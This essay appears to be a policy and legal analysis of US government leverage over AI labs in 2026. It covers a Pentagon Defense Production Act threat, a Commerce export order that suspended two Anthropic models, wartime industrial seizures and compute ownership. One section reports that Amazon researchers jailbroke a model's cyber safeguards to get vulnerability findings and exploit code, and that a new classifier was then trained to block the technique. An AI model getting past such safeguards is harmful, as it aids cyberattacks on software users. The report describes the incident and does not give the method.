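The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders to help carry out their decisions. A judge in New York refused, saying the government was asking for authority that Congress had chosen not to give it. The Pentagon would have a stronger case because in the Defense Production Act, Congress did give the president power to compel production. Courts might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product. Carrying out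 the order would also require Anthropic's researchers, whom the Act does not let the government conscript.

Rozenshtein thought Hegseth most likely wanted the restrictions out of the contract. Other evidence suggests that this might not have satisfied the Pentagon. A senior official told Axios that the aim was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards, and the government later complained in court about limits that Anthropic had trained into Claude. A new contract would have left those limits in place. If they were the problem, the Pentagon would have had to demand that Anthropic remove them, which was the demand for which it had the weakest legal argument.

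Bullock expected that if Hegseth issued an order, Anthropic would obey under protest, because deliberate disobedience is a crime under the Act, and ask a judge to suspend the order. A judge can sometimes grant such a request within days, which would have been much faster protection than the gold-mine owners had in the 1940s.

### Training a model as speech

The First Amendment generally stops the government from forcing people to express views they reject. Anthropic could argue that training Claude involves editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, and that an order to remove the model's objections to mass surveillance would force the company to express the opposite view. Lawyers disagree about whether training a model counts as expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that the First Amendment protects some algorithmic choices about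 what to show users, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

The government could respond that it wanted a working tool, and that nobody would mistake a classified analysis of phone records for a statement of Anthropic's opinions. That response is strongest when the model sorts data or helps control equipment. It is weaker when Claude explains why it will not do something, since Anthropic has trained it to give such explanations. The speech argument also helps Anthropic less against the second demand, because removing a clause from a contract would not change the model's answers.

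The lawsuits raised a separate speech question: whether the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Lin found that it had, while the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar claim about the other designation. A company could lose the argument that training is speech and still win a retaliation claim, because public statements about AI policy, such as Amodei's, are clearly speech.

### The report about Nvidia

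In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Act to influence who ran Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November after reports about his private life, and the board restored him on 23 November. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays the Post's account that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, discussed the Act as leverage over the weekend before Huang's return. The Post relied on three unnamed people who knew about the discussions.

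The Act does not let a president choose a company's chief executive. But one of the three, an administration official, explained that officials could use it to make Nvidia shift more production to military projects. That could have disrupted the company's plans and reduced its profits, giving the board a reason to bring Huang back. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute told the Post that the law did not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts and that export controls would work better, according to Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*.

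The Pentagon denied the whole account. Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law* reports that an unnamed official said "the conversations described between DOW senior leaders never happened" (DOW stands for Department of War, the administration's preferred name). The official added that neither Hegseth, Feinberg nor the under secretary had proposed any such thing.

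Even the Post's account left it unclear whether the idea reached Trump or Vice President JD Vance, or whether anyone mentioned it to Nvidia. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the board did not see the talks as a threat. Trump did openly press for Huang's return, and said he had spoken to the board himself. The board had plenty of reason to listen to him even if no one mentioned the DPA.

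### Whether a threat can work without an order

Rozenshtein argued that a credible enough threat might change Anthropic's behaviour, whether or not Hegseth could win in court. He quoted Baker's observation that "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage to achieve a result". Earlier governments had succeeded with such threats. In 1946 railroad unions settled while Truman was asking Congress for power to draft strikers, a power he never got. The directors of Power Jets sold their company after Sir Stafford Cripps said he would take back its factory.

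Anthropic did not give in, so the DPA threat failed in the case that prompted Rozenshtein's argument. Unlike Power Jets, which had no source of money other than the government, Anthropic could afford to refuse. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put the company's value at $380 billion, about 1,900 times the size of the Pentagon contract, though a ban that also covered military contractors could cost it more than losing that contract.

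Hegseth also weakened the DPA threat by pairing it with the threat to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He would have had to justify a DPA order by arguing that national defence required Claude, but the designation required him to argue that Claude was too risky to keep. Once he had ordered its removal, he would have found it much harder to persuade a judge that the military could not do without it.

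Other AI companies reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work, but they did so before the ultimatum expired and may simply have wanted the business. If some have since become more careful about refusing the Pentagon, they are more likely to be reacting to what it did to Anthropic in March than to the unused DPA threat. The Nvidia case is no clearer, since nobody has shown that the board knew about the idea.

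Officials may still prefer threatening a company to issuing an order, because a company that gives in never challenges the government in court. Anthropic could go to court in March 2026 because Hegseth had by then issued formal designations. If it had accepted his terms in February, no judge would have considered whether the Act allowed him to impose them.

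## The June 2026 order restricting two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to let any foreign person use them. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic tightened Fable's safeguards and promised to work with the government on future releases.

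### From release to shutdown

Fable and Mythos are versions of the same model. Anthropic gave Fable strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and sold it to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending their software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power.

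After the government learned of Amazon's findings, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive. Bloomberg obtained the letter, which the department did not publish. In the passage that News Times (2026) reprinted, Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

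The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore allowed a Canadian engineer in Seattle with permanent residence to use Fable, but not her Canadian colleague on a temporary work visa. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the order took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking users abroad would not have been enough, because a foreign student in Boston could still have logged in, which would have violated the order. Anthropic continued to sell its older models.

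The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it could have kept some of the people best able to fix the safeguards away from the model. An article on Lawfare, a legal website, says that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born, and concludes that such a ban shuts out most of their engineers. That conclusion overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents.

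The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter arrived. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and it refused. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). According to CEPA, a policy institute, Anthropic says it got a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and that officials never genuinely sought its cooperation. Even by Michael's account, the company had very little time to investigate.

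### The argument over the danger

In the letter, Lutnick said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not present the evidence. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

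Anthropic replied the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

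Those tests came from the company with the most to gain from them, but independent experts also had doubts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. If a Chinese model could already do what the jailbroken Fable did, keeping Fable from Chinese spies would have denied them little.

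The government's better argument was that the order could prevent a more serious breach. Anthropic had said that the model underlying Fable could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and Anthropic had said that someone would probably find a broad way around them eventually. An official could reasonably have treated a small breach as a warning. But the same reasoning would apply to any lab with a comparable model, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict the others.

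That difference in treatment made some people suspect that the order was revenge for Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February. Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by saying that events kept proving he was right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. But Hegseth did not issue the order, so his comments are weak evidence of Lutnick's motives.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does such assessments. He did not describe any findings.

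### How a letter can bind one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive technology abroad or giving it to foreigners. Normally, the department publishes a list of controlled items, and any company can look up whether it needs a licence. But the department can also tell a single company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new rule. The department had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

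Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The regulation fits the stated fear of Chinese and Russian spies. But Lutnick used it to require a licence for foreigners from every country, including allies, and Mayer Brown could find no precedent for that.

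Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asking what evidence he had and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the Act requires before treating something as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later said there had been no interagency review and that BIS letters of this kind did not need one. His answer explains why BIS could send a letter quickly, but not how the models came to count as an emerging technology.

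A company that receives a letter has few ways to contest it. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so a company that sues must argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers under the export laws. The government withdrew the order a week later, which gave it grounds to say that the court had nothing left to decide.

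### Whether using a model counts as an export

The department's legal case depends on what Anthropic gives a foreign user. The export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, which officials call a "deemed export". The rule fits Fable's weights well, because anyone who copies them onto a laptop, such as a French engineer in San Francisco on a work visa, has the model itself.

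If a customer in Paris asks Fable to summarise a contract, the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and she receives only the summary. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or its source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 the bureau said merely having potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. It concludes that Lutnick's theory is a considerable stretch.

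The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. But the rules do not treat giving someone a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The department could also reply that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for a cyber weapon. That is a better argument for controlling dangerous answers than for controlling a contract summary, and Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

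In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, but the bill had not become law by June. A judge could see the bill as a sign that BIS did not yet have that power, much as Justice Frankfurter reasoned in the steel case from Congress's earlier refusal to grant a seizure power. The comparison is limited, because a bill that has passed one house may simply be meant to remove doubt about a power BIS already has.

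### What each side conceded

| Date of Lutnick's letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for every foreign person | Licence required for every foreign person |
| 26 June | No licence for listed organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign employees | Licence still required |
| 30 June | No licence required | No licence required |

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place for Mythos. He kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, in a second letter, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models and listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards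 for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the government needed such an abrupt order.

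Anthropic promised more in its announcement than Lutnick had listed. It said it would give officials early access to important new models, assign staff to help test them, and set aside a significant amount of compute for government research, but it did not mention payment for the compute. The government dropped the licence requirement and accepted a model that someone might still jailbreak, without conceding that the order had been a mistake. Anthropic did not concede that the jailbreak had been serious.

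Lutnick reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no hearing or appeal. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July but limited Mythos to approved American organisations while it talked to officials about widening access. It no longer needed a licence to widen access, but it had good reason not to surprise the government again.

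### Control without possession

In practice, the order stopped Anthropic from selling Mythos or Fable, so it worked most like the wartime ban that closed the gold mines. It was more selective than that ban, which covered a whole industry under a published order. The government did not take ownership of the models, enter Anthropic's offices or appoint a manager. Anthropic kept its weights, staff and chips, and could have continued using both models internally with American staff. The letter of 26 June was closer to an allocation, because officials decided which organisations could have Mythos, even though the model was not scarce.

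If the order was lawful, the government probably did not have to compensate Anthropic for it. The gold-mine owners got nothing for a far longer closure, so Anthropic could expect little for 18 days. If officials had formally seized the company for the same 18 days and run it at a loss, the Pewee coal case suggests they would have owed it something. Export controls therefore let a government stop a product without the cost of a seizure. Anthropic also made promises about future models to get the June order lifted, which gave the government a say over models the order did not cover.

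An export control is much less useful for making a company do something. Lutnick could not have used one to make Anthropic retrain Claude for the Pentagon or put military work first. He could only withhold permission to sell and bargain over the terms for restoring it. That gives officials considerable leverage over a company that depends on new products and customers around the world, but less over one that would rather withdraw a model than change it.

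### Michael's statement and later use

The order came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system under which labs could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. He had expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not use the voluntary system.

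Michael went further in October. He had just become a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, where he was responsible for relations with the labs. When The Information, a technology news site, asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were. He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and on letting foreigners use certain technologies, and added that the executive branch had many other tools, including the Justice Department. The site's article, *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, presents this as a vow to use such powers against companies that do not cooperate.

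A month earlier, Michael had opposed nationalising AI companies or taking stakes in them. "We don't want government to get in the middle," he said, according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He evidently did not regard export controls as that kind of interference, though in June they had stopped a company from selling its best product. The 2018 Act is for protecting national security and foreign policy, so a company that received a letter after criticising officials could also quote his October remarks in court as evidence that they were punishing it.

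There is no public record of a second such order against an AI company, but labs may have become more careful anyway. On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request.

The government's next large step on export controls came in November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule restricting exports of advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had backed the Remote Access Security Act. This time BIS published its terms and invited comments, though the rule took effect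 before it had received them. The same rule formally removed an unenforced Biden-era control on exporting model weights, the part of a model that export law fits best. BIS kept the option of restricting a model by private letter.

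## Why some takeovers were accepted and others were not

A takeover works smoothly only if several groups accept it. Owners can sue, workers can strike, and legislators can withdraw the government's power to take over companies. None of the eight cases below satisfied every group, and the group that resisted varied from case to case.

| Case | Legal authority | State of war | Purpose | Who managed | Payment | Length | Court review | Outcome |
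|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads, 1917–20 | 1916 act, then a 1918 act | Declared | Clear congestion, raise money | Railroad executives who left their company posts | Rent based on past earnings | 26 months | Court of Claims for disputed rent | Congress returned the lines under tighter regulation |
| North American Aviation, 1941 | Inherent power | Peace | End a strike | Company managers under an officer | No statute set terms | 23 days | None | Strikers won much of their claim |
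| Gold mines, 1942–45 | War powers statutes | Declared | Free labour and equipment | Owners, with most work stopped | None | Nearly 33 months | Supreme Court denied payment in 1958 | Owners obeyed, then sued |
| US coal mines, 1943–44 | War powers, then a 1943 act | Declared | End strikes | Company executives as federal managers | Small award to one owner | About 13 months, in two periods | Supreme Court ruled on losses in 1951 | Miners struck again and won more pay |
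| Short Brothers, 1943 | Defence Regulation 78 | Declared | Raise output | Directors the minister chose | Market price of the shares | Permanent | Courts upheld the price | The state kept the company |
| Montgomery Ward, 1944–45 | 1943 act, disputed | Declared | Enforce a labour ruling | Federal officials | Act promised fair payment | Two weeks, then ten months | Two courts disagreed | The chairman resisted throughout |
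| US railroads, 1950–52 | 1916 act | Undeclared war in Korea | Prevent a strike | Company managers under the Army | Act set no terms | Nearly 21 months | Courts ordered strikers back | Owners cooperated, workers lost patience |
| Steel mills, 1952 | Inherent power | Undeclared war in Korea | Prevent a strike | Company presidents as federal managers | Order set no terms | 55 days | Supreme Court ended the seizure | Owners won, workers struck |

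### The closest pair

Truman seized the railroads in 1950 and the steel mills in 1952 in similar circumstances. Both industries supplied the war in Korea, and both times he acted shortly before a national strike. The Army took the railroads on 27 August 1950 (Truman Library, 1950), the day before the unions had planned to strike. Managers kept their jobs in both industries, but the railroad companies cooperated while the steel companies immediately sued.

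Before the Army took over the railroads, an assistant secretary telegraphed them and the unions to ask whether they would work under Army control, and both agreed (Kirkpatrick, 2007, *When an Army at war must help at home*). The Army assigned 46 officers, a sergeant and eight clerks full time to oversee 194 companies, and it interfered only when necessary to keep trains running.

The legal state of war does not explain the difference. The peace treaty with Japan took effect on 28 April 1952, so the United States was still formally at war with Japan when Truman seized the mills. His lawyers chose not to rely on this, and Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion commended the Solicitor General for disclaiming any powers based on a declared war (FindLaw).

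The statute is a better explanation. In *Executive Order 10155* (Truman, 1950), Truman said he needed the railroads for purposes "needful or desirable in connection with the present emergency", which closely follows the wording of the 1916 act. He had no such act for steel. Still, the railroad companies had another reason to cooperate, because the Army mostly left wages alone during the dispute. The steel companies expected officials to impose a raise they had just refused, which best explains why they sued. The missing statute best explains why they won, since they would probably have lost in court if Truman had had one.

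Truman was also far less popular in 1952 than at the start of the Korean War. That may have encouraged the companies to fight, but two cases are too few to separate its effect from the effects of other factors.

### A declared war and a prior statute

The 1917 railroad takeover best supports the idea that people accept takeovers because their country is at war. The companies handed over almost the whole network eight months after Congress declared war. Montgomery Ward is evidence against the idea, because its chairman, Sewell Avery, defied two seizures during a much larger war, whereas the owners of North American Aviation cooperated with a seizure in peacetime.

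A legal state of war also did little for Truman once the fighting had ended. The country was still formally at war in May 1946, when railroad workers struck against the government. The National WWII Museum's *Wages and Working Conditions* reports that fewer than 300 of the usual 24,000 freight trains delivered their loads. In December 1943 and August 1950, when soldiers were in combat, the unions called off their strikes after the Army took over. Workers seem to have cared more about whether soldiers were fighting than about whether the country was legally at war.

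The steel and railroad seizures, taken together, are the best evidence that a prior statute helped a takeover gain acceptance. The main exception is North American Aviation. Roosevelt cited no statute when he seized its plant in 1941, but the company wanted the plant open and the strikers' national union wanted them back at work, so neither had a reason to challenge his authority.

Justice Robert Jackson thought statutes helped because they told people what the government could do to them. In the steel case, he complained that nobody knew what compensation the owners could claim or what event would end the seizure. This is a good point, but it doesn't explain why the railroads cooperated in 1950, since the 1916 act left the same questions open. The act did little more than authorize the president to take over the railroads, which was apparently enough for the companies to cooperate.

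### Payment to owners

The first railroad takeover suggests that payment can lead owners to accept a takeover, since most of the large railroads signed contracts for the rent that Congress offered. The gold-mine owners got nothing and fought the government in court for years. But the shareholders of Short Brothers received the full market price of their shares and still took their case to the House of Lords.

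Payment would have been less useful in the steel dispute, because the damage was "difficult, if not incapable, of measurement", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's official summary. If the government had imposed the raise, a steel company could have calculated its extra wage bill for the weeks of the seizure. But its workers would have expected to keep the raise after the owners got the mills back, and nobody could have known what wage the company would otherwise have negotiated.

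Paying the owners does not address the objections of workers who oppose a takeover. The coal miners of 1943, for example, did not care whether the government compensated the mining companies.

### Shared sacrifice

Short Brothers is also the best evidence for the idea that people accept control when everyone gives something up. British workers had accepted industrial conscription in 1940, and the purchase was popular with the Labour movement partly because the shareholders lost money. The American coal mines are evidence against the idea. By 1943 the government was drafting men and taxing excess profits at 90 per cent, yet the miners repeatedly stopped work.

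In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that a similar demand for balance changed tax policy. Governments in the world wars conscripted men but not capital, and many owners of capital profited from war orders. Heavy taxes on the rich became a way to compensate everyone else. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), they had criticised the usual explanation for such taxes, which is based on democracy and workers' parties, for ignoring mass warfare.

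In *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel reviews the book and gives its main figures. In countries that mobilised for the First World War, the top rate of income tax rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent in 1920. In comparable countries that did not mobilise, it rose from 10 to 17 per cent. In the British Parliament, appeals to compensation grew from under 6 per cent of arguments about tax fairness before the war to 62 per cent during it.

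Hemel accepts that mass wars raised taxes on the rich but doubts that fairness was the reason. If young men risk their lives, fairness would seem to require more from everybody at home, including people on ordinary incomes. High rates also lasted long after the wars. In the United States the top rate stayed above 90 per cent for more than a decade after the Korean armistice, so many veterans ended up paying it. He suggests that ordinary people may instead have won these taxes because the government needed their labour and military service.

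The coal mines fit Hemel's suggestion well. The miners had no better claim to a raise in November 1943 than in May, but by November the government had seen that it could not get coal without them.

*The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) offers a way to separate the influence of fairness on tax policy from that of the need for money. Britain's war debt was a national burden, but deaths varied from place to place, so if debt alone drove tax policy, constituencies that lost more men should not have wanted different taxes. Tchaouchev matched the home addresses of 839,626 British war dead to census records and estimated the death rate among conscripts in each of the 509 constituencies in England and Wales.

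Between 1918 and 1935, each extra percentage point in that death rate was associated with 0.47 points more of the vote for left-wing parties. The left would have won about 1.4 points more in a constituency where 13 per cent of conscripts died than in one where 10 per cent died. MPs from places with more deaths were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and the link was strongest among Conservatives, who usually opposed them. Tchaouchev says the need for revenue probably mattered as well, but his results are still the best evidence here that sacrifice itself changed what voters wanted.

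Owners could sometimes avoid their share of the wartime burden. Dorr and Shin (2021), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, use data on up to 18 countries and conclude that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

In *Warfare State* (2011), the historian James Sparrow explains acceptance more by what people thought citizens owed one another than by money. He argues that Americans accepted a much larger federal government in the Second World War partly because they took part in it as taxpayers, bond buyers and war workers. Officials asked them to compare their efforts with those of soldiers at the front, which made both strikers and employers who profited from the war look selfish.

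### Conditional consent

A theory by the political scientist Margaret Levi can explain the miners' behavior. In *The Contingencies of Consent* (Levi, 1997), she argues that people feel little duty to obey a government they think has ignored or betrayed them, and that they become less willing to contribute when they learn that others are not contributing.

Suppose navy orders force two pump makers to turn away farmers. Each may accept this if it is sure the other has to do the same. If one ignores the navy and takes the other's farm customers, the other has good reason to stop complying. The same reasoning helps explain why officials would not let Avery defy the War Labor Board.

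*Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, 2019) separates trust from legitimacy. A trustworthy government keeps its promises, treats people fairly and delivers what it is supposed to deliver. A legitimate one can also justify its power by principles that most people share. Levi expects people to obey only under coercion if they think their government is neither trustworthy nor legitimate. Those who trust it but don't consider it legitimate will comply if they believe it will make others comply. Those who both trust it and consider it legitimate will comply without coercion or that assurance.

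Her main wartime example is Canada, where English speakers volunteered for the army in large numbers and French speakers resisted. French speakers distrusted the federal government because it had broken promises about bilingual education, and French-speaking recruits had reason to fear that officers would give orders only in English. Many also believed that the government had no right to consider conscription unless an enemy invaded Canada.

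The miners of 1943 had a weaker version of this complaint, because the government that took over their mines had also capped their wages. Avery went further and denied that the Board had any authority over him.

Levi studied soldiers and taxpayers, who decide for themselves, while a company's directors have to consider lawyers and shareholders. A company may also comply only because it expects to lose in court. Levi also says it would be overwhelmingly difficult to vary trust and legitimacy separately to see how people respond.

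### A credible end date

The first railroad takeover is the best evidence that an end date matters. In 1918 Congress insisted on a time limit and rejected a bill that would have let the government keep the railroads indefinitely. The second takeover is evidence against this, because the Army took the railroads in 1950 with no deadline and the companies cooperated to the end, though the workers lost patience.

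*Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), by the political scientist Clinton Rossiter, studied how democracies had governed in emergencies and set out eleven conditions for doing so safely. Among other conditions, Rossiter wrote that the person who will use emergency powers should not decide when they begin or end, that the law should provide for their end from the start, and that no emergency measure should have permanent effects.

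| Rossiter's condition | US railroads, 1917–20 | Short Brothers, 1943 | Steel mills, 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the user decides when the powers begin | Partly: Congress declared war, but the president chose to seize | Partly: Parliament allowed the regulation, but the minister chose the company | No |
| Someone other than the user decides when they end | Yes, Congress | No, the minister never had to return the company | No, the Secretary of Commerce would decide |
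| The measure has no permanent effect | Mostly | No | Mostly |

Rossiter's conditions set out how governments should behave, so they need not predict what people will accept. Cripps plainly broke the condition about permanent effects when he bought Short Brothers, but most of his critics still agreed that the old managers had to go.

Jackson, who shared Rossiter's concern about who controls emergency powers, also cited the French "state of siege", which only parliament could grant and which it could also end. He quoted Churchill's wartime promise that in Britain "Parliament stands custodian of these surrendered liberties", though that promise did little to protect Short Brothers' shareholders.

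### Who lost from each takeover

None of the five explanations fits every case, but the people who fought a takeover were usually the ones who lost most from it. Shippers and taxpayers paid for the 1918 railroad takeover, so neither the owners nor the workers had much reason to resist. The railroad workers stood to lose most from the 1950 takeover, and the steel owners from the one in 1952.

I have to be careful with this pattern, since it comes from the same cases it explains.

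An owner's opposition also does little to predict who wins. Montgomery Ward's chairman and the steel companies both lost control against their will, but only the steel companies could sue a president who had acted without a statute authorizing the seizure.

### Whether government stays larger

People may accept a takeover because they expect it to end, but the economic historian Robert Higgs argues that emergencies never end completely. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he describes a ratchet effect, in which government shrinks after a crisis but stays larger than it would otherwise have been. Suppose a government spends 10 per cent of national income before a war, 40 per cent during it and 17 per cent afterwards. If spending would have reached 12 per cent without the war, the ratchet effect is the extra 5 points.

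Higgs cares more about the government's authority over economic decisions than about its spending. A government that buys copper on the open market has to show taxpayers what it spent. If it orders mills to supply copper at a fixed price, other buyers bear much of the cost and few people notice. The order that closed the gold mines worked the same way, costing the Treasury almost nothing. Higgs also thinks each crisis changes what people believe a government can and should do, which makes the next expansion easier.

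Some evidence supports him. Econlib's *Government Growth* traces New York City's rent controls to the Second World War. The railroad power of 1916 remained in force through two world wars, and Truman used it in a third conflict. When Congress asked in 1939 which emergency and wartime powers the president already had, the attorney general listed 99 separate grants. Novak (2025), in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, also argues that crises leave the public sector permanently larger. *Crises and government* (2018) found that government grew in the five years after a currency crisis and had grown more after ten, though a currency crisis is very different from a war.

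The economist Tyler Cowen objects that most of this growth would probably have happened without war. *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered*, a blog post by a writer whom Cowen persuaded to drop Higgs's theory, quotes his main example, Sweden. The country stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also growing well before 1914. Sweden shows that a country can get a large government without a war, but wars may still have had lasting effects elsewhere.

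The American record on takeovers mostly contradicts Higgs. The government returned the railroads, mines and factories, abolished the War Production Board and let its power to requisition property lapse in 1953. Congress also either limited or soon repealed each seizure power it granted. Higgs's ratchet is easier to see in taxes and dormant legal powers than in the ownership of American industry. Britain did nationalise its railways and mines, but only after voters elected a party that promised to.

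### Limits of the comparison

Eight cases are too few to show which explanation matters most, especially as the explanations overlap. By 1943 the United States had a declared war, seizure statutes, high taxes and a widespread belief that the controls would end with the fighting. Nobody can tell from those years which of these kept people cooperating. Truman's officials also copied methods from Roosevelt's, so the cases are not independent.

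Both countries won the world wars. Victory made it easier to remember the controls as worthwhile, and it let governments return property in an orderly way. A study of Germany, Japan or occupied France might reach different conclusions about what owners and workers will tolerate.

Much of the evidence also comes from the governments that ran the takeovers. Kirkpatrick, who wrote for the Army's history institute, calls interruptions to the railroads after 1950 rare. He describes only one strike action, the mass sick call of December 1950, though others followed in 1951 and 1952.

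Official lists also record only the takeovers that happened. They omit companies that gave in when an official first mentioned seizure, so the cases above probably overstate how often owners resisted.

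## How control of compute and model weights could work

Wartime governments took mines, railways and factories from the companies that owned and ran them, but AI labs often rent their chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A government order to take control of those chips would usually have to go to the cloud companies rather than the labs.

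### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, compares fleets of chips by converting them into an equivalent number of H100s, a common Nvidia chip. The figures below are its rough estimates for the end of 2025. Anthropic's, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.84 million to 1.72 million H100s.

| Lab | Computing power, in H100s | Main owners of the chips |
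|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Meta |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

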